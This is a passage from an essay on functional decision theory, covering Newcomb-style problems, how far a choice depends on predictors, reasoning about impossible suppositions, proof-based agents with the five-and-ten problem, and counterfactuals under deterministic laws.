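One commenter on the essay replies that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that each state of one corresponds to a state of the other, and that this is all the theory needs. If a chooser's simulation outputs its choice in French, the chooser can compare the case where the two outputs are "one box" and "une boîte" with the case where they are "two boxes" and "deux boîtes". Differences in weight, speed and power consumption between the chooser and the simulation would matter if the prize depended on them, but in Newcomb's problem it depends only on the choice.

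A version of Andy's game shows why the notation can't change the advice. Suppose the experimenters' simulator shows "both boxes" when the simulated Andy takes one, and "one box" when he takes both. Andy's winnings then depend on what the experimenters do with the display:

| | They allow for the reversal | They take the display at face value |
|---|---|---|
| Andy takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
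| Andy takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Andy should take one box if they allow for the reversal and both if they don't, so he needs to know how the display leads to the money. His choice doesn't depend on whether the simulator runs his algorithm with odd labels or runs it and then swaps the answers, because the output-node graph gives the same payoffs under either description.

This resolves the minus-sign case, but MacAskill has a harder one. Most accounts of physical computation map physical states to computational ones, and many mappings may fit the same process. He imagines that something in the US economy happens to be isomorphic to FDT's algorithm. Supposing that the algorithm gave a different output would then mean supposing that the economy was different too, which might matter far more than the contents of a box.

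Part of this worry concerns coincidences like the two pink calculators. Somebody could label yesterday's share prices so that they matched the steps of Andy's reasoning. The labels would not help predict today's prices, or what Andy would do if the prizes changed. A working calculator gives the right answer even to sums nobody has tried on it. Requiring a mapping to hold for untried cases rules out labels invented after the event. Unintended processes might still pass this test, and a mapping could be so complicated that most of the computing happens in the mapping itself.

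Demski, commenting on a draft of MacAskill's essay, agrees that a successful account must not count the economy as an instance of the algorithm, and calls this one of the main obstacles to finding such an account. He also thinks that other theories require a fact about which computation a system is running. If whether an organism suffers depends on the computations in its brain, there must be some fact about what those computations are. People who hold that view of the mind therefore have a reason to expect a solution. MacAskill can reply that this only shows that they face the same problem.

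### From nationality to a model of the chooser

MacAskill also considers predictors who run nothing like the chooser's algorithm. The predictor might go by nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She might know how the chooser has acted before, or have painted the transparent box in the chooser's favourite colour to make it harder to leave behind. A predictor only has to do better than chance to create a Newcomb problem. MacAskill expects FDT to treat these correlations as merely statistical and take both boxes. FDT would then two-box in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate it, even though the case for one-boxing didn't seem to depend on how the predictor works.

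Several commenters accept that people should take both boxes when the predictor goes by nationality. If every Scot finds a million dollars in box B and no English person does, the payoffs are the same as in the soda trial, with nationality in place of the soda, and taking both boxes gains everyone $1,000. Even an evidential chooser who knows their own nationality takes both. So the appeal of one-boxing depends at least partly on how the predictor works. The answer is less clear when the predictor goes by past behaviour, because the same way of reasoning may have produced both the earlier choices and the present one.

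Nationality can also be more closely connected with the reasoning than it first appears. Demski supposes that 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and that this has something to do with why they take both boxes. If one reader's reasoning led to taking one box, the other readers' reasoning might too. Suppose the predictor fills box B for Scots only if she expects most of them to take one box. If non-readers who take one box make up 46% of Scots, the readers' output could raise the share to 56%, and each reader should take one box. If those non-readers make up 70% of Scots, the readers' output doesn't affect what is in the box, and they should take both.

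MacAskill also argues that predictors differ from mere causes only by degree. Suppose a physical process S, like the smoking lesion, tends to make people take one box and also tends to put money in box B. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose that S affects the box through another agent, who looks at S and puts the money in if she sees that it will make the chooser take one box. FDT presumably recommends taking one box in this case, because the agent is making a prediction. But she might understand what she is doing only partly or not at all, and FDT's advice would have to change at some level of understanding. In another version, S itself becomes more complicated in tiny steps until it resembles a predictor. MacAskill finds it implausible that a minute physical change in S could affect how many boxes one should take.

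A similar series could start with the nationality predictor. She might next ask about the chooser's home town, then their schooling and past choices, then talk to them for an hour, and finally simulate their brain.

A commenter who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* questions the step where MacAskill adds an agent, because S may still be upstream of the decision. If the agent fills the box based only on S, she is just a link between S and the money, however clever she is. Her prediction depends on the chooser's output only if she works out what the chooser will conclude, so that a different conclusion would have led her to treat the box differently.

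The same commenter and Demski point out that small changes can flip the advice of any decision theory. If one hotel's price falls a penny at a time, a traveller will eventually switch to it from another. This is a good reply as long as the values of the options also change gradually, as they do here. When the traveller switches, the new hotel is barely better than the old one. But if sharing an algorithm were a yes-or-no matter, one tiny step in the series could change one-boxing from $1,000 worse than two-boxing to $999,000 better, a jump in value that the hotel example doesn't have.

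The jump disappears if dependence comes in degrees. The earlier measure of dependence was *f* − *g*, the chance that box B is full if the output is "one box" minus the chance if it is "both boxes". For the simple nationality predictor, *f* − *g* is zero, but it can rise smoothly towards 1 as the predictor learns more about how the chooser reasons. At 0.0009, taking both boxes is better by $100, and at 0.0011, taking one is better by $100. The advice changes between these values, where the wrong choice costs the chooser at most $100. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's remark that an imperfect model weakens subjunctive dependence without eliminating it.

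Allowing for degrees of dependence resolves the argument from gradual refinement. It also helps with Hanson's objection, since an opponent with different memories may be likely, but not certain, to reach the chooser's conclusion. It doesn't resolve the US economy example, because a sufficiently contrived mapping could make the match exact.

They also leave the chooser to find *f* and *g*. MacAskill calls FDT a promissory note until it has an account of subjunctive dependence, and *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, an essay from June 2026, similarly complains that the theory is too underspecified to give real recommendations. This is too harsh for exact copies and working calculators, where any reasonable account would make the dependence almost complete, but it is fair for the 29 opponents with different memories and for most human predictors. Demski answers that CDT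 also takes its causal graph as given, but grants that a method for learning physical causes may seem easier to find. Finding *g* for someone who will take one box requires asking how likely box B would be to contain the million if that person's function returned "both boxes". The function never returns that, so, as Kocurek points out in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, FDT needs a theory of what follows from impossible suppositions.

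## What it means to suppose that a fixed function had another output

If a decision is the output of a computation, every deliberation involves supposing something impossible. A drinker comparing vanilla with chocolate supposes first that their computation returns vanilla, then that it returns chocolate. The computation has only one output, so however many options there are, all but one of the suppositions contradict mathematics, just as the false equation "678 × 987 = 669168" does.

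In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion). Someone who supposes that the product is 669168, when it is actually 669186, can subtract one from the other to get 18 = 0. Dividing by 18 gives 1 = 0, and multiplying by a million gives 1,000,000 = 0. A drinker could then prove that either ice cream pays a million dollars, nothing, or any other sum. A false supposition about the drinker's own output has the same effect, so they can't use logic alone to work out which flavour pays more.

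People still distinguish good reasoning about impossibilities from bad. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, give an example from computer science. If P equalled NP (roughly, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve), the cryptography that protects the internet would fail. They think this claim would still seem right even after a proof that P and NP differ, and that "If P equalled NP, the internet would be safer" would still seem wrong. Classical logic gives no reason to prefer the first claim to the second. Philosophers call statements about what would follow from something impossible counterpossibles, and a theory that chooses between outputs needs an account of which ones to accept.

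### Suppositions that nobody has refuted

Yudkowsky's answer depends on what the chooser knows. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Before anyone had proved it, mathematicians could reason coherently about what would follow if it were false. Now that they have a proof, they can derive a contradiction from that supposition, and any statement at all follows from a contradiction. Nobody can work out all the consequences of what they believe, so people have to consider suppositions that may turn out to be impossible.

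Andy can consider both of his outputs in this way because he doesn't yet know which one his computation returns. But he can already see that he and his copy will choose the same thing. Timeless choosers may therefore imagine impossible worlds too. Yudkowsky's claim is that they don't know these worlds are impossible, whereas causal choosers imagine worlds that they could recognise as impossible.

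Decision theories disagree about what would follow from acts that the chooser doesn't perform, so ordinary observation can't settle the matter. As a second argument, Yudkowsky suggests a test in which the chooser tries the other act once, out of curiosity. Suppose abscesses are uncomfortable but not fatal, and an evidential chooser who lacks the gene CGTA avoids gum. They expect many abscesses if they chew it. If they chewed it for a few months, they would have as few as any other non-carrier who chews, so their forecast would be wrong. By contrast, a timeless chooser who experimented with taking both boxes would get the $1,000 they had expected.

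This is useful evidence about how genes and predictors behave, but it doesn't quite test the supposition. Someone who takes both boxes out of curiosity has a new reason, so they are running a different computation from the one that returned "one box", and nobody can observe that original computation returning something else.

### A chooser who can predict the choice

Someone who took only one box in each of a hundred earlier games can guess what they will do in the next, but Yudkowsky argues that this guess is not knowledge of a logical fact. As long as they admit even a tiny chance that more thinking will change their answer, they cannot rule out either output.

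That allows the chooser to suppose the unlikely output, but they still need to know what else to suppose along with it. Yudkowsky and Soares show that simply conditioning on an unlikely act can go badly. In their example, someone can take either $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray hits the chooser's brain and reverses the choice, and the chooser then needs a $1,000 hospital check-up. An evidential chooser who is almost certain to take the $1 believes that if they took the $100, a cosmic ray would be the reason. Taking the $100 then looks like a loss of $900, so they take the $1. Their belief is accurate, because they only ever take the $100 when a ray has hit them.

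Conditioning on an unlikely output could have a similar effect. Suppose a chooser is almost certain that their computation returns "one box". Most of the remaining probability may come from scenarios in which they misread the rules or made a reasoning mistake. If they condition on "both boxes", they will mostly be considering those scenarios rather than an ordinary game with a different decision.

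Functional decision theory avoids this by intervening. Fiona, the FDT chooser in Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, is nearly certain that she will take only box B and that it contains a million dollars. She still leaves the extra thousand, because when she supposes that her function returns "both boxes", she infers from her graph that box B would probably be empty. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to expecting elliptic curves to have different properties if Fermat's Last Theorem were false. But mathematicians know that the theorem is true, and Yudkowsky's earlier answer ruled out this kind of supposition. Fiona's reasoning is sound only if there is a right way to reason from something one knows to be impossible.

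A chooser might try to avoid supposing that her fixed function had another output by asking what would happen if she had used a different function, which is at least possible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a chooser who goes through a list of functions, imagines having each one, and then does what the best of them would do. But the predictor has modelled the function she actually has, which is the one that goes through the list. To keep the prediction in line with her act, she must imagine that everyone who models this function finds it behaving like some other function on the list. She is then still supposing that a function returns something it doesn't return.

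Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT, but they regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They argue that a chooser only needs to reason about some impossibilities, such as how a predictor's forecast would differ if the chooser's function had another output, and that people manage this fairly well. In 2017, when the twin prime conjecture was an open problem, they also pointed out that mathematicians reason comfortably about whether it is false. These examples show that people have workable habits for such cases, but not that there is a correct answer for those habits to approximate, which a critic would doubt.

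### A graph of mathematical facts

Soares and Fallenstein examine two attempts to replace such habits with a formal procedure. Both are versions of updateless decision theory, but the first compares options on the same kind of graph that FDT uses.

Somebody has to supply the graph, and it isn't enough to find all the exact copies of the chooser. Soares and Fallenstein describe a prisoner's dilemma in which the other player does the same as the chooser 80% of the time and the opposite 20% of the time. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3, and the other player gets 0. With an arrow from the chooser's algorithm to the other player's act, and a random variable that decides between copying and opposing, the two outputs are worth:

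- Cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6
- Defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

Without that arrow, the other player cooperates with some fixed probability *p*. Cooperating is then worth 2*p* and defecting 2*p* + 1, so the chooser defects. The result therefore depends on the arrow, which a procedure that only looks for copies of the chooser's algorithm would not draw.

This opponent's program refers directly to the chooser's program, but other algorithms may correlate with the chooser's program without mentioning it, or may contain a rough model of it. When the procedure changes the value of one node, it needs information about how much the output of each of these algorithms should change. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the graphical approach needs a better notion of how changing one logical fact can affect another. FDT assumes this information is available, and Yudkowsky and Soares say it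 isn't clear whether anyone can construct the required graph within Pearl's framework.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that some functional decision theorists hope to do without the graph by conditioning on the statement that the function returns a given act. That statement is logically false for every act except the one the function actually returns, and Yudkowsky and Soares had no definition of conditional probability that worked for logically false statements.

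### Searching for proofs

The second attempt replaces the arrows with proofs. It treats the world as a program E, which contains the chooser's program A somewhere inside it and computes an outcome. The method uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which is strong enough to prove things about programs. It works like this:

1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst.
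2. Starting with the best outcome, go through the acts in a fixed order. For each one, check whether Peano arithmetic proves "if A returns this act, then E returns this outcome".
3. Return the first act that has such a proof. If none does, go on to the next outcome.
4. If no act has a proof for any outcome, return the first act on the list.

In a prisoner's dilemma against an identical program, with the payoffs above, the best outcome is 3, which a player gets only by defecting alone. Two identical programs can't do different things, so there is no genuine proof that either act leads to 3. The next-best outcome is 2. If A cooperates, so does the other program, and this gives a proof that cooperating leads to 2. The search therefore returns "cooperate".

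The proof search did not require the assumption that the two players were running the same algorithm. If the other program were written in a different language, or its author had disguised it, a proof that it always gives the same answer as the first would work just as well. This would remove much of the difficulty of identifying instances of an algorithm, at least in worlds simple enough to write as a program.

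No program can always determine whether a proof exists, so Soares and Fallenstein offer the method as a definition of the best act rather than a program to run. The method fails when chance affects the outcome, because there may be no proof that an act leads to any particular result. Peano arithmetic may also be too weak to prove the necessary statements, especially if other players are searching for proofs about what the chooser will do.

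A more serious problem comes from the "if" in step 2. In classical logic, "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always returns "Low", in a world where High brings 3, Med brings 2 and Low brings 1. Peano arithmetic easily proves that this program doesn't return "Med", so it also proves "if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3". If the search checks Med before High, it selects Med as the best act, although High would have been better.

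### Five dollars or ten

A spurious proof can also determine what an agent does. Suppose that an agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. Its program first looks for a proof of the following statement, S:

*If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0.*

If there is a proof of S, the agent takes the $5, because S makes that look like the better act. If there isn't, it takes the $10. Surely there is no proof, one might think, because the second half of S is wrong. But consider what would follow if there were one:

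- The agent would find the proof and take the $5.
- It would get $5, so the first half of S would be true.
- It would not take the $10, so the second half would be true as well, because its "if" part would be false.

So if S has a proof, S is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that whenever Peano arithmetic can prove that a statement is true if it has a proof, it can also prove the statement itself. S therefore has a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

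The agent has made no logical mistake, and S is true. But the second half of S is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10, and it doesn't take it because of the proof. Anyone asked what the $10 was worth would say ten dollars. Since the agent doesn't take the $10, there are also proofs that taking it would bring $10 or a million dollars, and the agent's choice depends on which proof it looks for first.

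The search in the previous section avoids the trap because it starts with the best outcome. Suppose it checks the $5 before the $10. It first looks for a proof of "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $10". The agent gets whatever it takes, so Peano arithmetic could prove this only by proving that the agent doesn't take the $5. But if the search found that proof, it would return the $5, which contradicts what was proved. So no such proof exists if Peano arithmetic is consistent. The search moves on to "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10", which follows from the payment rule, and the agent takes the $10.

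Soares and Fallenstein give the general argument, which they credit to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, for the case where the program under examination is the search itself. Either the program gets the best outcome on its list, or there is no act that Peano arithmetic can prove the program won't take. In the second case there are no spurious proofs to find. The program then meets Yudkowsky's condition in an exact sense, because its own axioms can't refute any of the outputs it considers.

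The protection doesn't extend to other programs, such as the one that always returns "Low". One could reply that this program doesn't choose anything, so it has no best act to find. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, ask how complex a program has to be before it counts as an agent, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would qualify. The protection also doesn't extend to expected utility. A version of the method that handled chance would have to condition on "A returns this act", which has probability zero for every act that A doesn't return. Soares and Fallenstein also ask which laws of logic would break if a deterministic algorithm returned something other than its actual output, and what else would then change. They are not sure these questions have meaningful answers.

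### Which mathematical facts to hold fixed

Even a genuine proof can mislead a chooser, because an output has upstream causes. It follows from other mathematical facts, including what each of the computation's subroutines returns. If the output had been different, would those facts have been different too?

Suppose that the experimenters assign the sodas by the quadrillionth digit of π, and hand out the Chocolate Soda if it is even. Unknown to the drinker, the drinker's computation contains a subroutine that works out the same digit and selects chocolate if it is even and vanilla if it is odd. The digit now plays the role that the soda played in the original trial, but unlike the soda, it has an arrow to the output. To ignore the digit, a timeless chooser has to cut that arrow, much as a causal chooser cuts the arrow from the soda to the choice.

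A proof search would not make that cut. Suppose the search is limited to proofs too short to calculate the digit. From the text of the drinker's program, it can prove that if the program returns chocolate, the digit is even and the drinker gets the million, and that if the program returns vanilla, the drinker gets only the thousand. So it returns chocolate. Both implications are true, but an implication can run from an effect back to its cause, just as evidence can.

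Perhaps a chooser should not always hold upstream facts fixed. Suppose Andy's computation passes Newcomb's problem to a subroutine, R, which evaluates the options. Andy's computation then returns whatever R recommends. The predictor runs only R and fills box B if R recommends one box. R's recommendation is upstream of Andy's output, just as the digit was upstream of the drinker's output.

| Upstream fact | If the chooser holds it fixed | If it varies with the output |
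|---|---|---|
| Digit of π that assigns the soda | Vanilla is better by $1,000 | Chocolate is better by $999,000 |
| Recommendation that the predictor computes | Both boxes are better by $1,000 | One box is better by $999,000 |

Someone who wants both vanilla and one box must hold the digit fixed and let the recommendation vary. The natural justification is that R does Andy's deciding for him, so R's output is the one to vary, while the digit plays no part in weighing the options. This seems right, but it relies on a boundary between a chooser's reasoning and the things that influence it, which the graph doesn't show. Many subroutines fall somewhere in between. One might estimate a probability, and another might only compare two sums of money. If Andy supposed that the comparison had returned something else, he would be supposing that 1,000,000 was less than 1,000, which would also change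 the result wherever else those numbers are compared, including at every bank.

The same uncertainty affects dealings with other people. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, which they credit to Slepnev, between a human and an agent that can simulate the human perfectly. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that many dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The human has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor, expects it to give way, and writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, which is the best reply to a 9. But the human wrote 9 only because they expected the agent to give way. If the agent could treat that expectation as depending on its own algorithm, it might refuse to give way, and a human who expected this would have asked for less. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that better prediction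 should leave the agent worse off. To get more than one dollar, the agent would need to know whether the human would still have written 9 if the agent's algorithm had returned something else.

### Choices under deterministic laws

Causal theorists face a related problem about physical acts. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, supposes that the laws of nature are deterministic, so that the laws and the initial conditions of the universe together settle everything that happens. Three claims then seem true of someone who had a choice and might have chosen otherwise:

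- No law of nature would have been broken.
- The initial conditions would have been the same.
- Something that is actually true would have been false.

Most theories also accept that if two things would have been true, then so would anything they jointly entail. But unbroken laws and the same initial conditions entail that everything happens as it actually did, including the choice, which contradicts the third claim.

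David Lewis gave up the first claim and held that a different choice would have taken a small miracle. Gallow shows that this view can lead a causal chooser to make a bad bet if the chooser is certain that the laws are deterministic and never broken.

| | No law is ever broken | Some law is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Bet a | $10 | $0 |
| Bet b | $1 | $11 |

Bet a is obviously better. But bet b looks better to a chooser who thinks that doing otherwise would require a miracle, whichever bet they are about to take. If they are about to take bet a, they expect $10 from it and believe that bet b would have paid $11. If they are about to take bet b, they expect $1 from it and believe that bet a would have paid nothing. A similar bet on the initial conditions raises the same kind of problem for anyone who gives up the second claim.

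Gallow keeps all three claims and gives up the rule for combining them. One evaluates a supposition with a causal model, holding fixed whatever is not downstream of the act. In one model, the laws are not downstream of the bet, so they would have remained unbroken. In another, the initial conditions are not downstream of the bet, so they would have been the same. A model's variables must be able to take every combination of values. Making the other bet is impossible if the laws are unbroken and the initial conditions are the same, so no correct model includes the bet, the laws and the initial conditions together.

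One could try to treat outputs in the same way, with a program's text in place of the initial conditions and the rules of arithmetic in place of the laws. If the drinker's computation had returned chocolate, its text would have been the same, and arithmetic would still have held, but one must not combine these two claims. An FDT graph does something similar when it changes an output and leaves the program alone. Gallow's conditions don't allow this, because a variable for the output has only one possible value. A person could have taken the other bet if the laws or the initial conditions had been different, but a computation could not have returned anything else under any laws. To admit such a variable, one would have to weaken "possible" to "not refuted by anything the chooser knows". That would work for a chooser who is still undecided, but not for one who has already proved what they will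 do.
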